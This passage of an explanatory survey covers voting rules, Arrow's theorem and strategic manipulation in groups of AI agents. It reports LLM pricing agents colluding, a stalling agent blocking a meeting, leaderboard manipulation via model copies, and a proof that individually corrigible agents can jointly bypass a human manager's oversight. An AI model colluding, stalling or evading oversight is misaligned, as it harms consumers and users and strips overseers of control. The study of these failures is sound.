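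Sanctions change the incentives instead. They deter collusion if *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the probability that evidence of collusion triggers a sanction, *S* is what the sanction costs the seller and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the two-seller example, Δπ is 34 − 22 = 12 per round. If *p* is 1/4, the sanction has to cost the seller at least 48 for each round of collusion.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a public rulebook enforced by a program that looked for signs of market division. Offenders moved from a warning to a fine to suspension, but could regain good standing. The researchers ran 90 markets under each set of rules. The average severity of collusion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.1 without rules to 1.8 with sanctions, and the share of markets with severe collusion fell from 50% to 5.6%. But the program looked for much the same signs that the researchers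 used to measure collusion, so both could have missed other kinds of collusion.

Garra compared three remedies in the two-seller pricing game, using the prompt that had produced the higher prices:

| Remedy | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 |

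The damages grew with the amount and duration of overcharging. The agents didn't know the formula and saw only their reduced profits, yet prices fell almost to the competitive level. The third seller chose random prices around 1.47 and had the largest effect, though part of that effect came from the ordinary competition an extra seller brings. Garra ran only seven markets per remedy, so the differences between remedies are approximate.

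Replacing colluding agents can raise prices further. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a small test with GPT-6-Luna in which three of five two-seller markets became collusive. The researchers then continued each of the three for ten rounds under different conditions. Prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 rounds with the original agents, in nine with one new agent, and in one with two new agents. But the new agents opened near the highest price allowed, so prices left the collusive range by rising above it.

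Penalties also require regulators to decide who is responsible. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers kept prices up, charging 1.85 on average, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and earned more. If regulators fined sellers for leading prices upwards, they would penalise the ones that gained less. If they based fines on profit instead, they would penalise the ones that only followed.

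## Voting rules for agents that want different things

The agents in the migration example still have to choose a language. The VCG rule would pick Rust, but it works only if the agents can pay and their values are on a common scale. Voting needs no payments, and most voting rules need only a ranking from each agent. However, different rules can pick different winners from the same rankings, and some sets of rankings have no clear winner.

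### Five voting rules

- **Plurality:** each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins.
- **Borda:** each voter ranks all the options. With *m* options, a first place earns *m* − 1 points, a second place *m* − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place. The highest total wins.
- **Approval:** each voter approves as many options as it likes, and the option with the most approvals wins.
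- **Instant runoff:** each voter ranks the options. The option with the fewest first places drops out, its ballots pass to the next choice on each, and this repeats until one option remains.
- **Copeland:** every pair of options meets in a majority vote, and the option that wins the most of these contests is elected.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-against-one majority vote. Copeland's rule always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, but the other four rules may not.

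Procaccia and Singh (2026), in *Voting Rules*, give an example in which the rules disagree about almost everything. Here it is with 100 agents choosing among five plans, V to Z:

| Agents | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | V | W | X | Y | Z |
| 16 | W | Y | X | Z | V |
| 3 | X | Y | W | V | Z |
| 8 | X | Z | W | Y | V |
| 18 | Y | Z | X | W | V |
| 22 | Z | X | W | Y | V |

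Plurality elects V with 33 votes, although 64 agents rank it last and it would lose to any other plan head to head. Borda elects W with 247 points, just ahead of X with 244. Copeland elects X because it is the Condorcet winner. Instant runoff elects Y. X drops out first because it has only 11 first-place votes, W and Z follow, and Y then beats V by 67 to 33.

The approval winner depends on how many plans each agent approves. V wins if each approves only its favourite, W if each approves its top two, and X if each approves its top three.

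Theorists still disagree about whether W or X should win, a dispute that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces back to Borda and Condorcet themselves. Condorcet's supporters favor X because it wins all four of its head-to-head contests. Borda's supporters instead add up the votes an option would receive across all its contests, which equals its Borda score, and W has the higher total. W loses to X by 51 to 49, but its 79 to 21 win over Y adds many votes to its score.

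### The majority cycle

In the migration example, A ranks Rust first, TypeScript second and Go third. B ranks TypeScript, Go, Rust, and C ranks Go, Rust, TypeScript. A and C therefore prefer Rust to TypeScript, A and B prefer TypeScript to Go, and B and C prefer Go to Rust. There is no Condorcet winner, because whichever language the group picks, two of the three agents prefer the same alternative.

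Plurality gives each language one vote. Borda gives each 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points, and under Copeland each wins one pairwise contest. Such ties are common under Copeland's rule when no Condorcet winner exists, according to Electowiki's *Condorcet method*. Instant runoff begins with a three-way tie for last place, so the tie-break decides the winner. Rust wins if Go is eliminated, TypeScript wins if Rust is eliminated, and Go wins if TypeScript is eliminated.

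Rankings alone don't determine an approval vote. If each agent approved every language worth at least 2 to it, TypeScript and Go would tie with two approvals each. Rust, which has the highest total value, would come last with one.

The agents might instead vote between two languages first, and then between the winner and the third. If they start with Rust and TypeScript, Rust wins and then loses to Go. In general, the language that enters last wins, so an agent that sets the order of votes can choose the outcome.

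Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. It is uncommon in groups this small. Three agents can rank three options without ties in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule could avoid such problems altogether. His theorem concerns a finite number of agents that each rank the same list of options, with ties allowed, and a rule that turns their rankings into a group preference. If there are more than two options, no rule meets all five of these conditions:

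1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings. With ties, each agent can rank three plans in 13 ways, so three agents have 2,197 combinations. A designer who doesn't know what the agents' users will want has to be ready for all of them.
2. **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking of the plans, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. If the top plan turns out to be impossible, the agents then know which to try next.
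3. **Weak Pareto.** If every agent strictly prefers one plan to another, so does the group.
4. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no agent whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
5. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two plans depends only on how each agent ranks those two. If agents change their minds only about Go, the group's order of Rust and TypeScript must stay the same.

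Majority voting on each pair of plans fails only the second condition, and Borda fails only the fifth. To see how Borda fails, suppose A moves Go from last place to second, so that its ranking becomes Rust, Go, TypeScript. Rust and TypeScript were tied at 3 points each, but TypeScript now drops to 2 while Rust stays at 3, even though no agent has changed its preference between them.

### Why the conditions clash

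*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) shows that any rule that meets the other four conditions has a dictator. The first proof goes as follows, with any number of agents and the three languages as options.

1. **Go can't land in the middle.** Suppose every agent ranks Go either first or last. Then the group must do so too. If it didn't, it would rank, say, Rust at least as high as Go and Go at least as high as TypeScript. Now let every agent move TypeScript above Rust. Because Go is at one end of each ranking, they can do this without changing how they compare Go with either language. By independence, the group still places Rust at least as high as Go and Go at least as high as TypeScript, and therefore Rust at least as high as TypeScript. But every agent now prefers TypeScript to Rust, so by weak Pareto the group must too, which is a contradiction.
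2. **One agent tips the balance.** Start with every agent ranking Go last, so that the group does as well. Let the agents move Go to first place one at a time. Once all have done so, the group must rank Go first. By step 1, Go can't climb gradually, so it jumps from last to first when one particular agent moves it. Call this agent P.
3. **P decides between Rust and TypeScript.** Suppose P prefers Rust to TypeScript, while the others rank those two in any way. Let P put Go between them. Let the agents that moved Go before P rank it first, and let the rest rank it last. Every agent now compares Rust with Go as it did just before the jump, so the group prefers Rust to Go. Every agent compares Go with TypeScript as it did just after the jump, so the group prefers Go to TypeScript. The group must then prefer Rust to TypeScript. By independence, this holds wherever the agents put Go. The same argument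 works if P prefers TypeScript.
4. **P decides the other pairs.** Repeating the steps with TypeScript in Go's role shows that some agent decides between Rust and Go. When P moved Go in step 2, the group's order of Rust and Go changed although no other agent had changed its ranking, so the deciding agent must be P. Repeating the steps with Rust in Go's role covers TypeScript and Go.

P is therefore a dictator. The argument also works with longer lists of options.

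### What the theorem leaves open

Most teams of language models decide by majority vote, by consensus or by leaving the choice to a judge, according to Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*. Tillmann infers from Arrow's theorem that no optimal decision process exists for them, but the theorem shows only that every rule fails at least one of five conditions for some set of rankings. It doesn't compare the rules, so one of them may still be the best for a given purpose.

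Imperfect rules can differ greatly. In the 100-agent example, making one of V's supporters a dictator would impose a plan that 64 agents rank last, while Copeland elects a plan that beats every other head-to-head. With only two options, simple majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions. Votes on factual questions call for a different standard, because an answer can be right or wrong whatever the voters prefer.

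It is also debatable whether a good rule should meet every condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Gerry Mackie's objection that independence excludes relevant information. In the 2000 US presidential election, for example, the condition would have required the ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also running.

Weakening the ordering condition is less promising. Allan Gibbard studied rules under which the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be. If such a rule meets the other four conditions, it gives each member of some fixed set of agents a veto. Requiring consensus gives every agent a veto, which would leave all three languages tied in the migration example.

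### Preferences along a line

Suppose the agents also have to decide how often to merge their work. A prefers hourly to daily to weekly, B prefers weekly to daily to hourly, and C prefers daily to hourly to weekly. These preferences are single-peaked, which means the options can be arranged along a line so that each agent likes them less the further they are from its favourite in either direction.

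Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle if preferences are single-peaked along the same line and the number of voters is odd. The Condorcet winner is the median voter's favourite option. Here the median voter is C, whose favourite is daily merging. Daily merging beats hourly merging because C and everyone who favours less frequent merging prefer it, and they form a majority. It beats weekly merging because C and everyone who favours more frequent merging also form a majority.

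However, the guarantee covers only some sets of rankings. No ordering of the three languages makes the migration rankings single-peaked, which *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau, 2014) leaves for readers to check. If rankings of three options are single-peaked, the middle option is nobody's last choice, but B ranks Rust last, C ranks TypeScript last and A ranks Go last.

With an even number of agents, tied votes can make the group's ordering inconsistent even when preferences are single-peaked. A designer can prevent this by adding a "phantom" voter, a fixed ballot that is single-peaked along the same line. Discussion before the vote may also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to single-peaked, but language models may respond differently.

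### Adding values or comparing grades

The median voter's favourite wins however much the others dislike it. Adding up the agents' values takes into account how strongly each agent prefers one option to another, and it never produces a cycle. In the migration example, Rust has the highest total, 10.

But suppose B had reported its values on a scale twice as large, as 0, 12 and 4 instead of 0, 6 and 2. These numbers describe the same preferences, including how strong each is relative to B's others, yet TypeScript would win with 14. Amartya Sen proved that measuring the strength of each agent's preferences isn't enough to escape Arrow's result unless the strengths are also comparable between agents.

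The agents' values are easier to put on a common scale when each is a sum of money or a number of hours saved for the same company, and harder when the agents work for people who are strangers to each other. Even with a common scale, agents can exaggerate their values, a problem that VCG payments address.

Grades such as "good" and "poor" require less. In median grading, each agent grades every option, and the options are ranked by their median grade. If the migration values are treated as grades, Rust has a median of 1 and the other two languages have a median of 2. Rust comes last because one agent's enthusiasm for it doesn't raise its median. With an odd number of agents, median grading satisfies versions of all five of Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades.

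The agents still have to mean the same thing by "good". If their thresholds can differ without limit, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and an impossibility result much like Arrow's applies. Copies of one model may have more similar thresholds than people do, but their users' instructions could make their thresholds diverge.

### Choosing at random

A group can also use chance to break a cycle. The simplest method, random dictatorship, picks one agent at random and adopts its favourite. In the migration example, each language wins with probability 1/3. But in the 100-agent example, it picks the widely disliked V with probability 33% and the Condorcet winner X with probability only 11%.

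Maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in detail in 1984, use the majority margins instead. Let *m*(*x*, *y*) be the number of agents that prefer *x* to *y* minus the number that prefer *y* to *x*. A lottery that picks each option *x* with probability *p*(*x*) is maximal if, for every option *y*,

Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*(*x*) *m*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0.

In other words, no option beats the lottery by majority on average.

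This is also the condition for an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game. Two players each name a language, and the first receives the majority margin of its language over the second's:

| | Rust | TypeScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rust** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **TypeScript** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Go** | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The game is rock, paper, scissors with different names. Let *r*, *t* and *g* be the probabilities of Rust, TypeScript and Go. The condition requires *g* ≥ *t* against Rust, *r* ≥ *g* against TypeScript and *t* ≥ *r* against Go. Together these give *g* ≥ *t* ≥ *r* ≥ *g*, so all three probabilities equal 1/3.

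Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every set of rankings has a maximal lottery, and a linear program can find one. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it, so it chooses X in the 100-agent example.

The options in a cycle needn't have equal probabilities. Suppose a fourth agent joins with A's ranking and a fifth with C's. Rust now beats TypeScript by 4 to 1, while TypeScript still beats Go and Go still beats Rust, both by 3 to 2. The maximal lottery gives Go a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. Rust has become a stronger move in the game, so the equilibrium puts more probability on Go, which beats it.

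Randomness also has drawbacks. The original lottery has an expected total value of 25/3, about 8.3, compared with 10 for choosing Rust. The agents also need a source of chance that none of them can influence, and they must accept the result even though, whichever language is drawn, two of the three will want to replace it with the one that beats it.

### Consistent agents, inconsistent group

Agents often have to agree on reasons as well as on a plan. Suppose the three agents will release their software only if it passes its tests *and* they can undo the release. They judge these points as follows:

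| | Passes tests? | Can undo? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but majority voting leads the group to accept both conditions for a release and still reject the release. This is called the discursive dilemma. Judgement aggregation, the study of such problems, grew out of work by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager in 1986 on how panels of judges reach decisions.

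A majority cycle has the same structure. In the migration example, a majority accepts each of the statements "Rust is better than TypeScript", "TypeScript is better than Go" and "Go is better than Rust", but no single agent accepts all three.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved a counterpart to Arrow's theorem in 2002. For connected questions like these, no procedure can simultaneously accept every combination of consistent answers, treat all agents equally, decide each question by applying the same rule to the agents' answers to that question alone, and always return complete and consistent group answers.

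The group can drop one of these requirements. If it votes only on the two conditions and derives the conclusion from them, it releases the software. If it votes only on the conclusion, it doesn't, and it has no agreed reason why. The outcome therefore depends on the procedure. In this example, requiring unanimity for every "yes" also restores consistency, since all agents favour a release exactly when all accept both conditions. But then any agent can block the release, which may be acceptable for a step that is hard to reverse but may prevent too many routine ones.

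Researchers can also measure how closely a voting group behaves like a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. It then changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well a model that treated each country as one agent with its own goal could predict the new pollution levels, compared with a baseline of no change.

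The model's prediction error was 95% lower than that baseline's when countries used the VCG rule and 89% lower when they adopted the median citizen's choice. Under random dictatorship, the model did 9% worse than the baseline. Pollution levels lie along a single line, which suits median voting, so groups that choose among unrelated options may be harder to describe as one agent.

### Corrigible agents, incorrigible group

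Safety properties can also disappear when agents form a group. Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to let people oversee it, change it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible. The result concerns Nash equilibria and doesn't involve voting.

The starting point is a game with one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. Acting is worth *u* to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows *u*, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The human sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

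*e*<sup>*u*/β</sup> / (*e*<sup>*u*/β</sup> + 1),

where a larger β means more mistakes. The agent is corrigible if waiting is at least as good for it, on average, as either alternative. If its beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this holds exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). An agent that is unsure of itself gains from the human's knowledge, while a confident one mainly sees the risk of a mistake.

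Now suppose A and B each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, with one manager overseeing both. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget and earns 0.4 times the value of A's campaign plus 0.6 times the value of B's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = β = 1. Since 0.48 is below the threshold of 0.5, each is corrigible when the other is off. The table shows what A and B expect, each by its own beliefs:

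| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **A waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **A switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If B waits, A does slightly better by acting, because waiting would let the manager run only B's campaign, which A expects to lose money. If A acts, B does better by acting too. The only pure equilibrium is for both to act, bypassing the manager, although each expects to do better if both wait.

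The failure comes from different beliefs about the campaigns, combined with a manager who can make mistakes. Conflicting goals aren't the cause, because the agents and the manager all receive the same actual payoff. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would never be the worse choice.

Individually corrigible agents are guaranteed to remain corrigible as a group if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's contribution then cancels out when an agent compares its options. A small departure from this condition can make an agent stop waiting. If acting together brings an extra 0.15, an agent that expects 0.40 from its own action expects to add 0.55 when the other agent acts, which is above the threshold for acting without waiting.

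The main analysis covers two agents that move simultaneously, can't communicate, know each other's beliefs and don't revise them. Under its strict definition, a group is incorrigible if even one pure equilibrium has an agent that strictly prefers not to wait. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the idea with two nations' cyber-defence systems. Each gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. In this stag hunt, waiting is the better and safer equilibrium, but the group still counts as incorrigible because both acting is also an equilibrium. The advertising example is more worrying because there it isn't an equilibrium for both agents to wait.

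Anderson sees the result as part of a wider pattern, in which a group may also be harder to monitor than its members or have dangerous capabilities that none of them has alone. Testing agents one at a time would miss such problems. In the advertising case, a binding agreement to wait would help. Both agents would have reason to sign it, since each expects about 0.4 if they both wait and at most 0.1 from the equilibrium. Agrawal and colleagues caution that commitments and communication could make other cases worse, for instance if agents misrepresent what they intend to do.

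## Strategic ballots, copied agents and cloned options

So far every ballot has been an honest ranking, but an agent can sometimes do better with a false one. Suppose A's user starts a second copy of A, so that four agents vote on the language under plurality. The two copies vote for Rust, B for TypeScript and C for Go, and Rust wins. If the group breaks ties in favour of Go, B does better by voting for Go, its second choice. Go then ties with Rust at two votes each and wins, and B gets 2 instead of 0. The copies of A cannot prevent this, since even if both switched to TypeScript, the vote would tie again and Go would still win.

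The original three agents have the same incentive. Each language has one vote, so the tie-break picks the winner. Whichever language wins, the agent that ranks it last can get its second choice elected by voting for that instead.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no agent ever gains by misreporting its preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that hardly any rule has this property. As Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, state the theorem, it covers rules that accept every possible ranking of three or more options and always pick a single winner. For any such rule, at least one of these is true:

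- One fixed agent's favourite always wins.
- Some option can never win.
- For some set of rankings, an agent gains by misreporting.

The theorem is closely related to Arrow's. Suppose a strategy-proof rule never elects an option when every agent prefers the same other option to it. We can use this rule to build a group ranking. To compare Rust with TypeScript, we move both to the top of every ballot, keep each agent's order between them, and see which wins. The result can't depend on how the agents rank the remaining options. If an agent could change the winner from TypeScript to Rust by reordering its lower places, it would gain from doing so if it preferred Rust, and from undoing it if it preferred TypeScript. The group ranking therefore satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also meets Arrow's other conditions except non-dictatorship, though this takes more work to prove.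 By Arrow's theorem, the ranking therefore has a dictator, and so does the voting rule.

Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to worry about strategic voting even if everyone can do it. A popular option can lose because everyone expects it to lose, and the ballots then don't show how popular it was. Well-informed voters gain at the expense of the rest, and all voters put effort into strategy that they could have put into something useful.

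### Rules that reward honesty

The theorem assumes that agents may hold any preferences. If preferences are single-peaked, the median rule is strategy-proof. Suppose A wants the group to merge its work 8 times a day, while C wants 3 merges and B wants 1. Each agent names a number, and the middle one, here 3, wins. A can't raise the result, because reporting 3 or more leaves the median at 3 and reporting less can only lower it. Averaging rewards exaggeration, since A could report 20 and bring the average to exactly 8.

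However, the agents' actual preferences must be single-peaked. Conitzer and Walsh point out that a designer who rejected ballots that weren't single-peaked would force some voters to misreport their preferences.

Random dictatorship is strategy-proof for any preferences. An agent's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the agent's first choice wins, so the agent has no reason to name anything but its favourite. Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategy-proof rule involving chance is a lottery over rules in which only one agent's ballot counts and rules in which only two options can win. A group uses the second kind when it draws two languages at random and holds a majority vote between them. If the rule must also never pick an option when everyone prefers another, it has to choose a dictator at random.

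Gibbard's strict standard requires honesty to be best for every set of values that fits an agent's ranking, and maximal lotteries fail it. In the migration example, the lottery gives each language a probability of 1/3. If B valued Go at 5 instead of 2, the lottery would be worth 11/3 to B. If B then ranked Go first, Go would become the Condorcet winner and B would get 5 for certain.

### Computational difficulty as a defence

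In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a manipulable voting rule might still be safe if finding a false ballot that helps the voter takes too long. In their problem, one agent knows all the other ballots and wants a particular option to win. Under plurality, Borda and Copeland, a suitable ballot is easy to find if one exists. The agent ranks its preferred option first, then fills each lower place with any remaining option that can go there without beating the preferred one. If no remaining option fits in some place, no ballot can make the preferred option win.

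The problem is NP-hard for instant runoff, so probably no efficient algorithm solves every case. It is also NP-hard for Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates options with below-average Borda scores.

The NP-hardness of finding a successful strategic ballot is weak protection for a small group. NP-hardness describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with the number of options, and typical cases may be much easier. Five options can be ranked in only 120 ways and ten in about 3.6 million, so a program that has the other ballots can try every ranking.

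Agents rarely know all the other ballots, though. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested whether neural networks could learn to vote strategically without that knowledge. They trained over 100,000 small networks against eight voting rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received how much one voter valued each candidate, along with partial information about the election, such as the number of first-place votes for each candidate or the winner of each head-to-head contest. The network then chose a ballot, and they measured how much the voter gained on average compared with voting honestly.

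Borda and plurality proved easy to exploit. In the 100-agent example from the last section, plan W beat plan X under Borda by 247 points to 244, but any two of the agents that rank X first and W third could have reversed the result by ranking W last.

Instant runoff resisted manipulation when information was limited, but a voter with full information could exploit it more than some other rules. The least manipulable rules overall were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which ignores the narrowest win in every majority cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated.

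The worst-case difficulty of manipulating a voting rule was a poor guide to whether the networks could profit from doing so. They learned to profit under Nanson's rule in two of the three kinds of simulated election, even though manipulating it is NP-hard. In the third kind, where voters prefer candidates close to them on a two-dimensional map, even the best networks couldn't profit under Nanson, Split Cycle or Minimax, although Minimax is easy to manipulate in theory.

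In the first two kinds of election, knowing who wins each head-to-head contest was enough to gain something under all eight rules. With six candidates, first-place counts were of little use except under plurality.

In all these tests, one voter manipulated while the others voted honestly. Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when all voters are strategic, which is the more likely case among agents running on the same model.

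### Language models as voters

It is still unclear how often language models vote strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring this, but reports only calculated baselines, not results from language models. The benchmark contains 600 elections with five voters and three to five options, under plurality, Borda, approval, instant runoff and Copeland. In half of the elections, one voter can gain by lying. The model takes that voter's place and sees the other four ballots. The benchmark prompts it in one of four ways: to vote sincerely, to vote strategically, to bear in mind that honest voting matters, or to act as an expert in voting theory.

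In elections where a dishonest ballot can get a voter a better result, the rate of finding one ranges from 0% for an honest voter, by definition, to 100% for a program that tries every ballot. A random ballot succeeds in 22% of these elections. The random rate is higher for instant runoff (30%) than for Borda (13%), although the neural networks' results might suggest the opposite. It reflects how many of the possible ballots work, not how hard it is to find one by reasoning.

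An agent that can run code could do the exhaustive search itself. For small groups of agents, keeping ballots secret until everyone has voted is probably a better defence than a complicated voting rule.

### Copied agents

A user can copy an agent in seconds, which no one can do with a human voter. If each agent has one vote, the user can sway the result by adding copies. In the original three-way tie, one extra copy of agent A is enough for Rust to win under plurality.

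Strategy-proof rules don't help, because they remove the incentive to lie on a ballot but not to add ballots. Under random dictatorship, a user who runs eight copies of A raises Rust's chance of winning from 1/3 to 8/10. Under the median rule, two extra copies of A change the reports from 8, 3 and 1 to 8, 8, 8, 3 and 1, which raises the result from 3 merges a day to 8. False names cause the same problem in auctions, but there the owner at least risks having to pay.

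The obvious remedy is one vote per user rather than one per model, since two copies of a model that work for different people should have two votes. This requires a way to establish whom each agent works for. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) accordingly puts identity in the bottom layer of the infrastructure it proposes for agents that deal with one another.

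Extra copies of an agent add no power if the group requires unanimous consent, because each agent already has a veto. But one uncooperative agent can stall a group even if nobody meant to give it a veto.

Chugh and colleagues had a professor's agent arrange a staff meeting with the agents of several teaching assistants. The assistants' agents ran on GPT-5.4. In some runs, one assistant's agent answered promptly but always gave an excuse. The table shows how often the agents booked a meeting when they shared a group chat, over ten runs per setting.

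| Professor's agent | Assistants | All honest | One stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 60% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 90% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 80% | 50% |

The task didn't specify how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. GPT-5.4 often booked a time with the available assistants and then cancelled it when the stalling agent objected. Opus tended to leave the meeting unbooked while it waited for the professor to decide. A stated quorum, such as "go ahead if all but one can attend", would have settled both cases. The quorum would also have to count users, or someone could fill it with copies of their agent.

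### Cloned options

Options are as easy to copy as agents. If a group is choosing among drafts of a text, anyone can submit a slightly altered version of an existing draft.

This can decide the result under Borda. The three languages in the migration example tie at 3 points each. If A proposes a second, slightly worse Rust plan and every agent ranks it just below the first, the tie breaks in Rust's favor. The first Rust plan now wins with 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 points, ahead of Go with 5, TypeScript with 4 and the second Rust plan with 3.

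Under plurality, similar options hurt each other instead. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, give an example with 12 voters that fits the migration case. Five agents have A's ranking of the languages, four have B's and three have C's, and there are two Rust plans:

| Agents | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rust 1 | Rust 2 | TypeScript | Go |
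| 2 | Rust 2 | Rust 1 | TypeScript | Go |
| 4 | TypeScript | Go | Rust 2 | Rust 1 |
| 3 | Go | Rust 2 | Rust 1 | TypeScript |

TypeScript wins under plurality with four votes. Without Rust 2, Rust 1 would have had five votes and won.

Nicolaus Tideman defined clones in 1987 as a set of options that every voter ranks with no other option between them. They needn't be similar in any other way. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the set, or whether a given option outside it wins.

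Instant runoff passes the clone test. In the example, it eliminates Rust 2 first and Go second, and Rust 1 then beats TypeScript by 8 to 4. Rust 1 also wins if Rust 2 is left out. Split Cycle also passes, as does the Schulze method, which compares options by their strongest chains of majority wins. Ranked pairs accepts majority wins from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It passes only if ties are broken in a suitable way, for instance by one fixed voter's ballot, which gives that voter extra influence.

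Independence of clones doesn't determine which clone wins. Instant runoff elects Rust 1, although nine of the 12 agents prefer Rust 2. Berker and colleagues therefore study a stricter property, composition consistency, under which a rule must pick the best option from the best set of clones. Instant runoff, Schulze and Split Cycle all fail, while ranked pairs with a fixed tie-breaking voter passes. Berker and colleagues also show how to make any rule that treats options alike pass. Their method groups the clones, runs the rule on the groups, and then runs it again within the winning group. In the example, this elects Rust 2.

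The repair works only for exact clones. If a single agent ranks another option between two near-identical drafts, the drafts do not count as clones and the guarantee does not apply.

### Manipulating model leaderboards

Public rankings of language models are large elections in which both voters and candidates may be strategic. On Arena, formerly LMArena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site then fits a score *R* to each model so that model *j* beats model *k* with probability

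*e*<sup>*R<sub>j</sub>*</sup> / (*e*<sup>*R<sub>j</sub>*</sup> + *e*<sup>*R<sub>k</sub>*</sup>).

Arena scores AI models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes between pairs of answers. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a company can gain by submitting the same model more than once, even if every vote is honest. Each copy collects its own votes, so the random error in its score differs, and the company benefits from the luckiest copy. When two companies have equally good models, each has a 1/2 chance of first place, but a company that submits a second copy raises its chance to 2/3. Luck matters on Arena because the models are close. The top one won only 58% of its comparisons with the 20th.

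Hays and colleagues propose that companies rank their own models. If the votes contradict a company's order, the models involved all receive the lowest score among them. A copy the company ranked second can then never lift it above the score of the copy it ranked first, so the second copy no longer gives it an extra chance. The remaining gain from submitting anything other than each model once shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*s*, where *s* is the number of votes per pair of models.

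More votes also reduce this kind of luck, but they don't remove a second problem. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, build on a result that Bradley-Terry scores in effect follow the Borda count when voters have different preferences. They tested whether the weaknesses of Borda carry over, using about 100,000 stored votes on 55 models:

| Attack | Largest rise |
|---|---|
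| Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes | 20 places |
| Adding up to 10 copies of another model | 15 places |
| Adding up to 10,000 votes on favourable prompts | 15 places |
| Copies and favourable prompts together | 45 places |

The strategic votes helped even when the promoted model wasn't in the comparison, because they pulled down its rivals. The copied models worked like A's second Rust plan. The promoted model beat them unusually often compared with its competitors. Most gains from this attack were one to seven places.

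Choosing prompts that favour one model is the hardest attack to call cheating, because every vote can be honest. Adding comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which one model did well, raised that model from 33rd to 18th.

Fleisig and colleagues did not test these manipulations on a live ranking. They found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. A manipulation that took 10,000 votes in their test data would therefore take about 500,000 on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for coding and search, are closer in size to the test data. Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models cut the largest gain from copied models from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly.

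### Who chooses the rule

In the 100-agent example, four different plans could win depending on the rule, so the choice of rule can determine the winner. People who ask a language model to settle a disagreement often leave that choice to the model without noticing.

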